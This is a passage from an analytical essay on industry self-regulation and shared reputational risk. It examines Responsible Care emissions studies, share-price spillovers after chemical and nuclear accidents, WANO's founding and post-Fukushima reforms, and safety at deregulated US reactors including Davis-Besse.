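The association relied on embarrassment, as INPO did at its closed meetings. But INPO's ratings came from inspectors who had visited the plants, while a chemical executive rated his own company and could avoid embarrassment by being generous. The codes did ask members to audit some of their suppliers and customers, which is closer to policing, but nobody audited the members.

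### Emissions at members' plants

King and Lenox tested whether members of the programme became cleaner than other chemical companies. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which American plants must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Membership grew from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996. Most members were large, so they owned roughly a third of the facilities.

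King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the quantity that triggers an official response after a spill. That threshold is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for relatively harmless ones, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit in each year. A plant's score was the gap between its actual emissions and that estimate, and a company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

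Companies were more likely to join if they were large, made mostly chemicals, or had well-known names (measured by the share of New York University business students who recognised the company or its brands). These companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad name, so the policing calculation would predict that they would join. But companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were also more likely to join. They may have wanted help in catching up, or the protection of the association's good name without the expense of earning it.

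Members did not reduce their emissions faster than non-members. In the simplest comparison they improved significantly more slowly, but this result weakened when King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies. That stricter test relies on firms that joined or left during the period, and their performance did not change significantly when they did.

Emissions across the industry still fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996. King and Lenox estimate that non-members' annual rate of reduction was about 11 percentage points higher from 1990 onwards than in the three years before, but members' rate rose by only about 2 points. The programme may have helped reduce emissions at firms that never joined by drawing critics' attention to them. Those firms may equally have had easier reductions left to make.

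The study has other weaknesses. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier by comparison. The models also explain only a small part of the variation, because emissions often stay level for years and then drop when a company installs new equipment. Still, the results make it unlikely that Responsible Care gave members a large advantage in cutting pollution. Gunningham's *Policing Pollution* (1994), a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, had already identified collective-action problems in the programme.

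### Spillover losses after chemical accidents

*The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* suggests why members might have kept the programme going even if they became no cleaner than other firms. It uses ten years of data on the chemical industry and finds evidence that firms took part to maintain a benefit for the whole industry, rather than to obtain one reserved for members. Barnett and King looked for that industry-wide benefit in share prices.

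They searched newspapers for accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000 and found 359 possible cases. After they removed irrelevant events, poorly documented ones, accidents in which nobody was hurt and those that coincided with other company news, 92 remained. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they calculated the five-day abnormal returns of the other companies in a sample of 735 firms with chemical operations.

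An average accident injured three or four employees. Before Bhopal, it lowered the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3 per cent. The drop was about 1.1 per cent between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and negligible afterwards. A company worth $1 billion therefore lost about $3 million from another firm's accident in the early 1980s and $11 million in the late 1980s. Over the whole period, the company that had the accident lost an average of about 1.4 per cent, so in the late 1980s the other companies lost almost as much as the company responsible normally did.

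These averages rest on fewer accidents than the study's 30,751 observations suggest, because each accident supplies hundreds of observations. Only about 4 per cent of the observations come from before Bhopal, and 17 per cent from the years between Bhopal and Responsible Care. If every accident supplied the same number, the average for the first period rests on about four accidents and the average for the second on about sixteen. As with the utilities, share prices in one industry tend to move together, so the estimates are probably less precise than the reported statistics imply.

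The fall after 1989 might also have happened without Responsible Care, as memories of Bhopal faded. Barnett and King added the time since Bhopal to their model and found that it had no significant effect. More convincingly, the fall was concentrated in accidents at member companies. An accident at a member of the association hurt other firms about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident elsewhere before the programme, and about 0.3 points less once it was running. This shift remained when Barnett and King allowed for differences between years, so a general change in investors' mood cannot easily explain it.

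Members of Responsible Care were no better shielded than non-members when another company had an accident. A firm could therefore stay out and still enjoy the protection that members' efforts created. This is the same free riding as in the ten-firm example, but it did not destroy the programme. Some writers suggest that large chemical companies used their buying power to make suppliers comply, because chemical firms are among one another's main customers, but the evidence is anecdotal.

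Barnett and King suggest that the programme worked by reassuring people. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising and improved a centre that advised emergency crews during chemical accidents. One city manager who toured an Exxon plant told a trade magazine that his fears had eased, though he still thought it ludicrous to expect industry to be safe all the time. People who already know what a plant does and what can go wrong there may learn less from an accident, so they may have less reason to demand new rules for all other plants. Barnett and King did not measure the outreach, so this explanation is a plausible inference.

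### Reassurance and safety

The chemical companies appear to have reduced L, the term in the policing calculation for the loss each suffered from another's accident. The emissions record does not show that they also reduced the danger. A shared reputation can evidently lead firms to set up a joint programme, pay for it for years and benefit from it without making their plants safer. The nine firms in the example would have done the same if the publicity campaign had been cheaper than policing.

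But a company might reduce accidents without reducing emissions, for example by improving its valves and emergency drills. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran estimated that Responsible Care substantially reduced accidents at members' plants. If they are right, the programme did more for safety than King and Lenox's results suggest. The fall in spillover losses doesn't show whether plants became safer, because investors might also have reacted more calmly if the public had only become less afraid.

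King and Lenox compare Responsible Care with INPO, which they think may have succeeded because it could rely on sanctions. The nuclear industry had far fewer companies, and government regulation limited competition among them. The NRC could also punish a utility that ignored its peers. By 2000, INPO had twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then inspected each plant and ordered one to shut down. The threat of a shutdown made INPO's visits more valuable to the other owners, because it made a utility more likely to correct its faults. The chemical association behind Responsible Care had no comparable partner to enforce its codes, and antitrust law restricted the penalties it could impose by itself.

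In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, Andrew King summarises his research and reaches a similar conclusion about such programmes in general. Those that work use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members, and the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. An industry that sets up a programme to avoid regulation may therefore need a credible threat of regulation to make the programme work.

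Responsible Care became stricter after researchers criticised it. New leaders took over the programme after 2000 and, according to Barnett and King, reportedly disciplined some lax members. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King and Lenox could make their criticism only because federal law had required chemical plants to report their emissions since 1987. They write that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

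## Chernobyl, Fukushima and shared fate across borders

American utilities and chemical companies each had one national government to fear, while nuclear operators in different countries answered to different regulators and voters. Before 1986, an Italian utility had no practical way to inspect a plant in Soviet Ukraine. Yet the explosion at Chernobyl did more lasting harm to Italy's nuclear programme than to the other reactors at Chernobyl.

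Italy had one nuclear utility, the state-owned ENEL. In November 1987 Italians voted on whether to repeal three legal provisions: one let the central government choose a reactor site over local objections, one gave payments to towns that accepted plants, and one let ENEL join nuclear projects abroad. Between 70 and 80 per cent voted to repeal each one. Repeal did not require any working plant to close, but politicians treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power. By 1990 Italy had given up all its reactors, including two it was still building.

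None of the Italian reactors was of the Chernobyl type. At Chernobyl itself, the Soviet authorities had all three undamaged reactors running again by the end of 1987, and the last one ran until December 2000. American utility shares also fell after the accident. In West Germany, the Social Democrats, then in opposition, adopted a policy of abandoning nuclear power within ten years, while France and Japan kept building reactors.

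### Why operators founded WANO

The heads of the world's nuclear operators met in Moscow on 15 May 1989 to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), an international peer-review body that took many of its programmes from INPO. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms*, nearly all of the 150 authorities running nuclear plants, in 31 countries, came to sign the charter. Lord Marshall, who ran Britain's state electricity generator, told them it was "sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us".

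WANO's official history attributes the founding to shared fate, since Chernobyl had made it clear that "an event at one plant impacted every plant". The newspaper's report from the day lists a better public image among the association's aims. The operators probably wanted both to prevent accidents and to improve their image, as the American chemical companies did when they adopted Responsible Care.

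WANO carried out its first peer review in 1992 at Paks, a Soviet-designed plant in Hungary, using reviewers from other members' plants. By the policing calculation, Western companies had good reason to send reviewers. A French or Spanish utility sold no electricity to Hungarian households, so it could expect no rivalry gain from an accident there, and Italy had shown how large the spillover loss could be. Western engineers also believed that the older Soviet designs were more dangerous than their own, so an hour spent at one of those plants might lower the risk more than an hour spent at home.

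The visits were also cheap. Suppose fifteen engineers spend three weeks at a plant, and their pay, travel and preparation cost $200,000. If a serious accident there would cost one Western utility $100 million, the visit is worth the money to that utility alone if it cuts the chance of an accident by at least 0.2 percentage points. Other companies would still prefer to let that utility pay, but free riding is a smaller obstacle when the cost is this low. The visiting engineers also learned more about how another plant solved its problems.

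Fixing the problems the visitors found could cost hundreds of millions of dollars if a plant needed a new control system or a stronger building around the reactor. The Western utilities did not offer to pay for such work. Western governments and the European Community financed much of the improvement at Soviet-designed plants in the 1990s.

### What WANO could demand

WANO could ask a member to accept reviewers, report its mishaps and act on advice. It had no power to close a plant, and no international regulator backed it as the NRC backed INPO. Expulsion was a poor threat because WANO aimed to include every commercial operator. If it had expelled a careless company, the remaining members would have lost access to the plants they had most reason to worry about.

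Two decades later, WANO's managing director reported in *Post-Fukushima WANO* (Felgate, 2011) that reviewers had visited every nuclear station in the world, but that 21 stations had missed the goal of a review every six years, and some had gone 10 to 13 years between visits. WANO expected each reactor to report at least one problem a year, but about 30 reactors sent no reports. Of the most important events of 2010, 62 per cent were directly related to lessons the industry had already recorded. The gap between the best and worst quarters of the world's plants had not closed.

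These figures show that the association had persuaded everyone to join and most members to take part, but they are little evidence that it could make a reluctant member change.

### Fukushima and the other Japanese utilities

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the outside power supply to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The emergency generators started, but a tsunami about 15 metres high flooded them. The cooling systems failed and the fuel in three reactors melted.

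The rest of Japan's reactors closed one by one rather than under a single order. Japanese rules required a utility to stop each reactor for inspection about every thirteen months, and by custom the utility asked the prefecture's governor for consent before restarting it. After the accident the governors withheld consent, so reactors that stopped for inspection stayed off. In May 2011 the prime minister also asked Chubu Electric to shut its Hamaoka plant, which stands on a coast where seismologists expect a great earthquake, and the company agreed. The last of the country's 54 reactors stopped on 5 May 2012, according to Akarinohon's *Nuclear power in Japan*.

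Japan's new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, opened in 2012. Its rules took effect in 2013 and applied to existing reactors as well as new ones, with stricter assumptions about earthquakes and tsunamis. Matsuura, Yamazaki and Kugo (2017) report in *Present Situation and Trends of Nuclear Power in Japan After the Fukushima* that owners had applied to restart 26 reactors but only five had restarted, two of which a district court then stopped. By the end of 2024, 14 reactors had restarted.

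A utility with one 1,000-megawatt reactor that would have run at 70 per cent of capacity loses about 6.1 million megawatt-hours a year while the reactor is shut. If gas-fired power costs ¥10,000 a megawatt-hour more than the nuclear fuel, replacing that output adds roughly ¥61 billion a year to the utility's costs, or about $770 million at the 2011 exchange rate. Many Japanese owners paid for replacement power for years, though they passed part of the cost on to customers, whereas the owners of Babcock & Wilcox reactors in 1979 had paid for a few weeks or months of it.

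Japan's other nuclear utilities also helped to compensate the victims of TEPCO's accident. In April 2011 news emerged that the government might cap TEPCO's liability and ask the other utilities to cover some of the compensation. Ferstl and colleagues put the payments under discussion at about $50 billion and found that on 13 April the shares of every listed Japanese nuclear utility except TEPCO fell significantly. Parliament created a compensation scheme that August, and the other operators have paid into it since. The scheme resembles the American retrospective premium, but unlike American owners, who had known their maximum bill in advance, the Japanese owners learned of theirs after the accident.

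### Share prices in four countries

Ferstl and colleagues also measured how far investors expected the loss to spread. They compared the listed companies in Japan, Germany, France and the United States that had at least 1,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity with alternative energy companies. They estimated each share's normal behaviour using data from January 2008 to the day before the earthquake. Their model predicts a share's return from the movement of the market, the gap between the returns of small and large companies, and the gap between the returns of companies with low and high share prices relative to book value.

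The average cumulative abnormal returns, in per cent, were as follows. Those marked n.s. were not statistically significant.

| Companies | Nuclear, 14–18 March | Nuclear, 21 March–15 April | Alternative energy, 14–18 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | −9.9 | −15.3 | +3.2 (n.s.) |
| Japan without TEPCO | −3.0 | −8.9 (n.s.) | – |
| Germany | −6.4 | +1.2 (n.s.) | +39.6 |
| France | −6.3 | +3.7 (n.s.) | +13.4 |
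| United States | −3.2 (n.s.) | +1.3 (n.s.) | −0.5 (n.s.) |

The French and German nuclear losses are significant only at the 10 per cent level. The French figures rest on one nuclear company, Électricité de France (EDF), and one maker of wind turbines. Because the test is joint, a few badly hit companies can make a group's result significant. Even so, the order is plausible, since TEPCO's Japanese neighbours lost about 12 per cent over the five weeks, while investors in the United States seem to have expected little change in policy.

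The rise in German solar companies' shares after Fukushima is the clearest case in the nuclear record of rivals gaining from an accident. The shares rose by an average of more than 50 per cent in the first week, and one company's roughly doubled in a day, though German alternative energy companies as a group lost about 16 points of their gains over the following month. But these companies did not run reactors, and no nuclear operator could expect to take TEPCO's customers.

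### Germany's accident and Germany's decision

On Monday 14 March, the first trading day after the weekend of the explosions, Chancellor Angela Merkel announced a three-month moratorium. It suspended an extension of the reactors' working lives, and eight plants had to shut. On 30 May she announced that the eight would never reopen and that the other nine would close by 2022. (The last three closed in April 2023, after a short reprieve during the energy crisis.)

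Schug (2018), in *The Financial Impact of the Fukushima Reactor Meltdown on the Stock Returns*, tried to price the accident and the decision separately for the three listed German operators:

| Company | 11–15 March | Around 30 May | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| E.ON | €2.71 billion | €1.24 billion | €3.95 billion |
| RWE | €1.94 billion | €0.66 billion | €2.60 billion |
| EnBW | €0.11 billion | €0.27 billion | €0.38 billion |
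| All three | €4.76 billion | €2.18 billion | €6.94 billion |

The columns do not separate the cost of the accident from the cost of German politics. The March window includes the moratorium, which came on the same Monday as the worst news from Japan, so daily prices cannot distinguish their effects. By the end of May, investors had had ten weeks to guess that Merkel would close the plants for good, so the €2.18 billion measures only the part of that decision they had not expected.

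Schug also used different methods for the two columns. For May he subtracted the movement of the German market, as event studies usually do. For March he compared each share only with its own past average because, he argued, the tsunami had dragged down the whole index, especially insurers. Subtracting the market would cut RWE's March loss from 7.67 to 3.51 per cent, or from €1.94 billion to about €0.89 billion. The total of €6.94 billion is therefore probably too high an estimate of abnormal losses.

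Comparison with operators elsewhere in Europe better isolates the effect of the German decision, because they faced the same news from Japan under other governments. Schug's second sample contains seven of them, in Spain, France, Finland and the Czech Republic. As a group, their shares did not react significantly to the announcement of 30 May, whereas the German group's fell. In March, measured against the market, EDF lost 5.1 per cent, but the Spanish company Gas Natural Fenosa gained 5.7 per cent. Its main business was gas, and a country that closes reactors is likely to burn more of it.

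EDF also offers a rough comparison for March. It lost 6.3 per cent in the first week, about as much as the German companies, though France closed no reactors. But EDF made roughly three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power, and E.ON only about a quarter. If general alarm caused EDF's loss, it should have caused E.ON to lose a little over 2 per cent. E.ON lost about 6 per cent that week, which leaves about 4 points for causes specific to Germany. A single company is weak evidence, but the comparison suggests that most of the German loss came from what the government did, or what investors expected it to do.

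The decision also cancelled the extension, averaging twelve years, that Merkel's government had granted only in October 2010. Some of what shareholders lost in 2011 was therefore money they had not been expecting a year earlier.

### The American orders of 2012

On 12 March 2012 the NRC issued three orders. One required every plant to be able to keep its fuel cool after losing all normal and emergency power, first with portable pumps and generators kept on site and later with equipment brought from elsewhere. Another required owners to install reliable gauges in the pools that hold used fuel. The third required vents that would still relieve pressure after a power failure, but only at 31 boiling-water reactors with containments like or closely related to those at Fukushima.

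The industry put the cost of its response to Fukushima at about $4 billion, or roughly $40 million for each of the 104 reactors then licensed. That is twice the $20 million assumed for retrofitting a plant after Three Mile Island, though inflation had greatly reduced the value of the dollar in between. A company with ten reactors and shares worth $15 billion would have spent $400 million, or 2.7 per cent of its value. The American shares in the study by Ferstl and colleagues fell by 3.2 per cent in the first week. The study's test could not distinguish a loss of that size from chance, so the lack of a significant result does not mean that Fukushima cost American owners nothing.

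The utilities met part of the first order together by setting up two shared depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, from which trucks or aircraft could bring heavy equipment to any plant in trouble. This lets them limit the damage from another utility's accident without telling that utility how to run its plant.

### Why some countries closed reactors and others went on building

Similarity to the reactors that failed at Fukushima explains which plants had to buy vents, but not which had to close. The United States had 23 reactors with the same type of containment as the ones that failed, and the NRC let them keep running. Germany closed its reactors, though they differed from the ones that failed and faced no tsunami risk. Similarly, after Chernobyl, the Soviet Union kept its remaining reactors of that design, while Italy gave up reactors of other designs.

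Earlier opposition to nuclear power better explains the German and Italian decisions of 2011. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power in Germany, and large crowds protested when Merkel's government extended the reactors' operating lives in 2010. Her 2011 decision roughly restored the older timetable. Italy's government hoped in 2010 to build reactors again, but opponents had collected the signatures for another referendum before the tsunami struck. In June 2011 about 94 per cent of those who voted rejected the plan.

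The timing of a state election also mattered, though it is hard to say how much. Baden-Württemberg, which Merkel's party had governed since 1953, voted on 27 March, thirteen days after she announced the moratorium. Her party lost power there, and a Green became premier. Had the vote fallen a year later, she might have waited for the safety tests. But she confirmed the closures in May, after the election, so a wish to win it cannot be the whole explanation.

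Routine legal rules may deserve more attention than they usually get. In Japan, a reactor shut down routinely after thirteen months, and a nervous governor could keep it shut by doing nothing. In the United States, a licensed reactor kept running unless the NRC intervened. The same level of public alarm could therefore keep a plant closed in Japan but not in the United States.

Many governments continued their nuclear programs after Fukushima. China paused approvals for new plants in 2011 and resumed them the following year, but it kept building the reactors it had begun. The NRC licensed two new reactors in Georgia in February 2012. Felgate counted 66 reactors under construction around the world five months after the accident. France relied on reactors for about three-quarters of its electricity and could hardly have closed them quickly.

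How much an operator stood to lose from an accident abroad thus depended heavily on politics at home, which is a problem for international policing. Companies in countries with strong anti-nuclear movements had the most to lose from a careless foreign plant. But if that plant was in a country where voters had little say, its owner had less to fear from accidents abroad and less reason to accept mutual inspections.

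### What peer review had missed at TEPCO

TEPCO belonged to WANO. Its own account of the accident, published in March 2013, lists two earlier WANO reviews at Fukushima Daiichi and two more by a Japanese industry body, as well as a WANO review of the head office. The reviewers mainly raised points about operations, maintenance and radiation control, and TEPCO took some action on each. In the account, however, the company doubts how seriously its nuclear division took them. Employees were busy with constant audits and seem to have concentrated on receiving as few findings as possible.

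None of this addressed the weakness that caused the Fukushima disaster, which was that the emergency power supply stood where a large wave could flood it. WANO's reviews at that time covered how people ran a plant and largely excluded its design. Even thorough policing through these reviews could therefore have made almost no difference to the chance of this accident.

Other operators did have the relevant knowledge. After a storm flooded part of the Blayais plant in France in 1999, European owners greatly strengthened their defences against flooding, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2012). Japanese operators knew about it, and Carnegie thinks TEPCO could and should have done the same. TEPCO also had its own warning in 1991, when seawater from a corroded pipe disabled an emergency generator at Fukushima Daiichi's first reactor. In 2008 its engineers calculated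 that a tsunami might reach 15.7 metres at the site, but managers asked for more study. Newer reactors had better separated emergency power, but many of the staff thought rebuilding the older ones to match would cost too much.

The company had dismissed earlier accidents in much the same way. After Three Mile Island, the Japanese industry concluded from inspections that nothing similar could happen in Japan, and it regarded Chernobyl as the failure of a very different design.

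TEPCO hardly needed shared fate as a motive to prevent the Fukushima accident, since it lost the plant and the company was nearly destroyed. Its managers misjudged the danger, and outside inspectors ought to be most useful in correcting that kind of mistake. But they can only do so if they examine the right part of the plant and the owner cannot dismiss their concerns.

### What WANO changed

Six days after the tsunami, WANO asked all its members to check whether their plants could survive a total loss of power, a flood or a fire worse than the designers had assumed. The owners of every commercial reactor except those at the two Fukushima plants replied. The owners themselves reported that about a third of the reactors needed revised procedures and more than a tenth needed better access to equipment, WANO's chairman Laurent Stricker said in World Nuclear News' *Cooperation for the post-Fukushima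 era*.

Felgate asked an audience that August, "Did WANO fail?" By October, according to World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO*, the association maintained that the accident "was not a failure of WANO", but conceded gaps in its work on emergency planning, severe accidents, stored fuel and, to some extent, design. WANO was right about the limits of its mandate, but its members had set those limits. Felgate also listed external events that might have served as warnings, including the flood at Blayais and a tsunami at Madras in 2004.

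About 600 delegates met in Shenzhen on 25 October 2011 and unanimously approved the proposals of a commission of 14 senior executives. WANO's reviews would cover emergency planning, severe accidents, fuel storage and some aspects of design. Within six years, WANO would also review every member's head office, where people decide how much to spend on a sea wall. According to a WANO presentation, it would also grade plants, as INPO did. *WANO expands scope of activities* (2011), in the news digest Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire, mentions sanctions for members that did not comply and a staff nearly three times as large.

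According to NS Energy, WANO began reviewing each plant every four years instead of every six, with a follow-up visit halfway, and by mid-2013 it had completed 500 reviews since 1992, 81 of them since 2011. Those 81 amount to more than 30 a year, compared with about 22 a year before. In 2015 WANO announced that it had completed all twelve of its post-Fukushima projects. Because it keeps its findings confidential, outsiders cannot check whether the plants improved or whether WANO has ever imposed a sanction with serious consequences.

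WANO now has more than 125 members with some 460 reactors. José Gago has chaired it since October 2024. His predecessor, Tom Mitchell, told World Nuclear News that the association was moving from relying on a large review every few years to more regular contact (*WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows*). It was also planning a fifth regional centre, in Shanghai, and preparing for companies and countries new to nuclear power.

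The war in Ukraine has tested the claim of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) to stand apart from politics. Russian forces have occupied a Ukrainian nuclear plant since March 2022, and WANO has no means of removing them. In July 2022, the Chernobyl plant moved from WANO's Moscow centre, to which it had belonged since 1989, to the Paris centre, according to Chornobyl NPP's *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* (2022).

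### Japan's own inspectors

Japanese companies had tried peer review at home before Fukushima. In 1999, workers at a fuel factory in Tokai used an illegal shortcut to mix uranium and set off a nuclear chain reaction that killed two of them. Thirty-six companies then formed the Nuclear Safety Network to review one another. In 2002, TEPCO admitted that it had hidden faults found in inspections, and it had to stop all 17 of its reactors by April 2003 for further checks. In 2005, partly to win back public trust, the industry folded the network into a larger body, the Japan Nuclear Technology Institute, which reviewed Fukushima Daiichi twice.

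In November 2012 the industry replaced it with the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute (JANSI). Makoto Yagi, who led the utilities' federation, acknowledged "insufficient efforts in the past" (World Nuclear News, *Japanese industry bolsters nuclear safety cooperation*, 2012). JANSI was to work much like INPO, with guidance from WANO. In 2013 it planned to put one company's safety problems before the chief executives of the others, much as INPO's president did at his closed meetings. Matsuura and colleagues, who worked at JANSI, call it a self-regulating organisation but describe its peer review as voluntary.

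By then the Japanese utilities had better evidence of shared fate than any other group of firms in this history. All of them had lost their reactors for a time because of one company, and a second scandal could delay the restarts again. Such a scandal came to light in January 2026. *NRA's Measures in Response to Misconduct by Chubu Electric Power* (Taguchi 2026) refers to improper practices in defining the earthquake that the Hamaoka plant must withstand. Chubu Electric had used the result in its application to restart the plant.

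The utilities' federation treated this as the whole industry's problem. The Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF) reports that the federation's vice chairman, Yasushi Ando, apologised at an industry conference for a case that undermined trust in nuclear operations. But the utilities may not be able to do much about the next such case. In a speech, *JANSI Annual Conference 2026 挨拶*, Nuclear Regulation Authority commissioner Sugiyama (2026) called it unrealistic for the regulator to review applications on the assumption that they contain lies. He also thought it would be hard for companies to review the data in one another's applications.

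## Competition and new reactor companies in the United States, 1990s to 2026

Japan's utilities, like American utilities in 1979, could lose a lot from another company's accident and gain few customers from it. In the late 1990s, some American states began to make reactor owners compete. More recently, dozens of start-ups have set out to build reactors, and most of them have never built one before.

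### How reactor owners came to compete

The reforming states ended the utilities' regional monopolies on generating electricity and let power stations compete in a wholesale market. By 2010 fifteen states and the District of Columbia had done this, according to *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (Hausman, 2013). Utilities had sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies or moved them into unregulated subsidiaries. These merchant plants earned the market price, and no commission guaranteed that they would recover their costs.

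Competition created a rivalry gain that had hardly existed for utilities in 1979. When one reactor shuts down, the wholesale price in its region rises and the other power plants there earn more. Suppose an accident closes a reactor and raises the regional price by $2 a megawatt-hour for a year, and the owner of another 1,000-megawatt reactor in the region must close it for a month of federal inspections. If power sells for $40 a megawatt-hour and costs about $22 to produce, the month's closure costs the owner $13 million. The higher price earns the owner about $14 million extra over the rest of the year, so the accident leaves it slightly better off.

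But competition also raised the spillover loss for shareholders. When the hypothetical utility with an 800-megawatt reactor lost three months of output in 1979, its shareholders paid only $2.2 million for replacement power. At the prices above, a merchant owner's shareholders would bear the entire loss from a three-month outage, about $20 million.

An owner also gains from a rival's outage only if both sell into the same regional market, so a Texas plant earns nothing extra from an outage in Pennsylvania. A federal order, however, can close reactors anywhere. Because electricity is the same whoever makes it, households do not avoid a plant with a poor safety record the way passengers might avoid an airline. Mergers also reduced the incentive to free ride, since a company with ten reactors bears more of the loss from an accident at any one of them.

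David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, expressed the public worry in 2000 when he told the *New York Times* that a reactor buyer clearly had a commitment to nuclear power, but might also only want "to make a quick buck". There was also reason to expect less cooperation, because an owner that had found a way to refuel in fewer days now had a commercial motive to keep it secret. INPO existed partly to spread such methods.

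Every American utility with a nuclear plant still belonged to INPO in April 2026, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), a report for E&E News. Membership does not show how candid the utilities were with one another, though, and the best evidence on how competition affected safety is about individual plants.

### Safety at the reactors that changed hands

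In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared reactors that utilities had sold or transferred with reactors that stayed under price regulation. She used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change at the second group from the change at the first to remove improvements common to the whole industry. For example, if unsafe events fell from 1.0 to 0.6 a year at the sold or transferred reactors and from 1.0 to 0.75 at the others, the estimated effect would be a reduction of 0.15 events a year.

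The 2013 version covers 103 reactors. State politics largely decided which of them changed hands, and between 1996 and 1998, before any had, the reactors that later changed hands had safety records similar to those of the rest. Hausman chose measures that an operator would find hard to hide: initiating events (unplanned shutdowns and other unplanned changes in power), escalated enforcement (the NRC's more serious violation notices and penalties), fires, and workers' exposure to radiation.

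| Measure | Change after transfer | Change for a given level of output |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | −17% | −28% |
| Fires | −46% | −54% |
| Escalated enforcement | −35% | −42% |

The second column matters because the transferred plants also ran more, and a reactor that runs for more hours has more chances to go wrong. Earlier research by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had found that the plants' output rose by 10 percentage points of capacity. The estimates in the first column are imprecise. For initiating events and enforcement, they are compatible with anything from a large fall to a rise of about 6 per cent. In the second column, the results are significant at the 1 per cent level for initiating events, the 5 per cent level for enforcement and only the 10 per cent level for fires. Workers' total exposure fell by an estimated 25 per cent, but this estimate is also imprecise.

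An average reactor had slightly less than one initiating event a year, so a 17 per cent reduction is modest, at about one fewer event every six years. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), Lei and Tsai repeated the analysis of initiating events after correcting what they considered errors of method and data. They found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Neither study found that competition made the plants less safe.

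Hausman's explanation is that a merchant plant loses a great deal of profit during an outage, so its managers work harder to avoid mishaps that would shut it. This incentive to look after one's own reactor would be just as strong if no accident ever harmed another company. Her design also can't show whether competition weakened cooperation. If merchant owners had stopped telling the others about their mishaps, the regulated utilities would have lost the information too, and comparing the two groups might have shown no difference. Unsafe events were generally declining across the industry, which makes a serious breakdown in cooperation unlikely but does not rule out a mild one.

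In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) adds that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe. She also warns that her result depends on a regulator willing to close unsafe plants, and that it may not hold for a plant near the end of its life, because the owner has little future profit to protect.

### The hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse

A plant can do well on most of these measures while a serious danger grows. On 5 March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977, were repairing a cracked nozzle in the reactor vessel head, the heavy steel lid over the fuel. The nozzles are tubes through which the control rods pass. By chance, the workers found a cavity beside the nozzle with a surface area of 20 to 30 square inches. It went through all 6.63 inches of the carbon steel, according to *Lessons-Learned from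 Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. Only a thin stainless steel liner, not designed for the purpose, still held in the reactor's pressure.

Cooling water had been leaking through cracks in the nozzle, and its boric acid had eaten away the steel. If the liner had burst, the plant would have depended on its emergency pumps to keep the fuel covered. Congress's auditors, GAO (2004), called the corrosion the most serious safety issue for American commercial nuclear power since Three Mile Island.

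In 1993 the industry considered the danger of acid leaking from a nozzle and concluded that serious damage was unlikely, because someone would notice the leak first. The NRC agreed, according to its brochure *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*. At Davis-Besse nobody stopped the leak for more than four years, EHS Today reports. The NRC eventually suspected a leak there but let the plant run for a few more weeks because it thought the risk was small (CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run*).

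INPO usually evaluated a plant about every two years, so its teams would have visited about twice while the acid was causing the damage. Whatever they told the owner, FirstEnergy, the leak went undetected. The *New York Times* obtained INPO's confidential report on the case in November 2002. According to Ideastream Public Media (2002), an Ohio broadcaster, INPO blamed the damage on managers who had put production ahead of safety, and warned other utilities that they might have the same problem. INPO's failure is harder to excuse than WANO's at Fukushima, because management and maintenance were clearly within INPO's remit.

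Competition probably did not cause the corrosion. The leak had begun by early 1998, Ohio did not open its electricity market until 2001, and FirstEnergy's regulated utilities still owned the plant in 2002. But the case exposes a weakness in Hausman's explanation. Managers who prevent breakdowns because they fear losing output can, for the same reason, put off an inspection that requires a shutdown. A lid can corrode without causing a fire or an unplanned shutdown until it fails, so the problem might not have appeared in her data.

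The NRC set out to learn whether other lids were corroding. Within two weeks it required the owners of all 69 pressurized-water reactors, the type that has boric acid in its cooling water, to report on the condition of theirs. In February 2003 it ordered them to inspect the bare metal and test the nozzles on a fixed schedule. Owners of the lids most likely to crack had to inspect at every refuelling, and many owners decided to buy new lids instead. The order did not cover the country's 35 boiling-water reactors.

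Other owners therefore suffered only a small spillover loss, since most could do the work while a reactor was already shut for refuelling. FirstEnergy's plant stayed closed until 2004. The company also paid $28 million in fines and faced extra inspections until 2009, according to the NRC. A task force made 51 recommendations for improving the NRC's own work, and the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* records that senior managers accepted all but two.

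### Start-ups outside INPO

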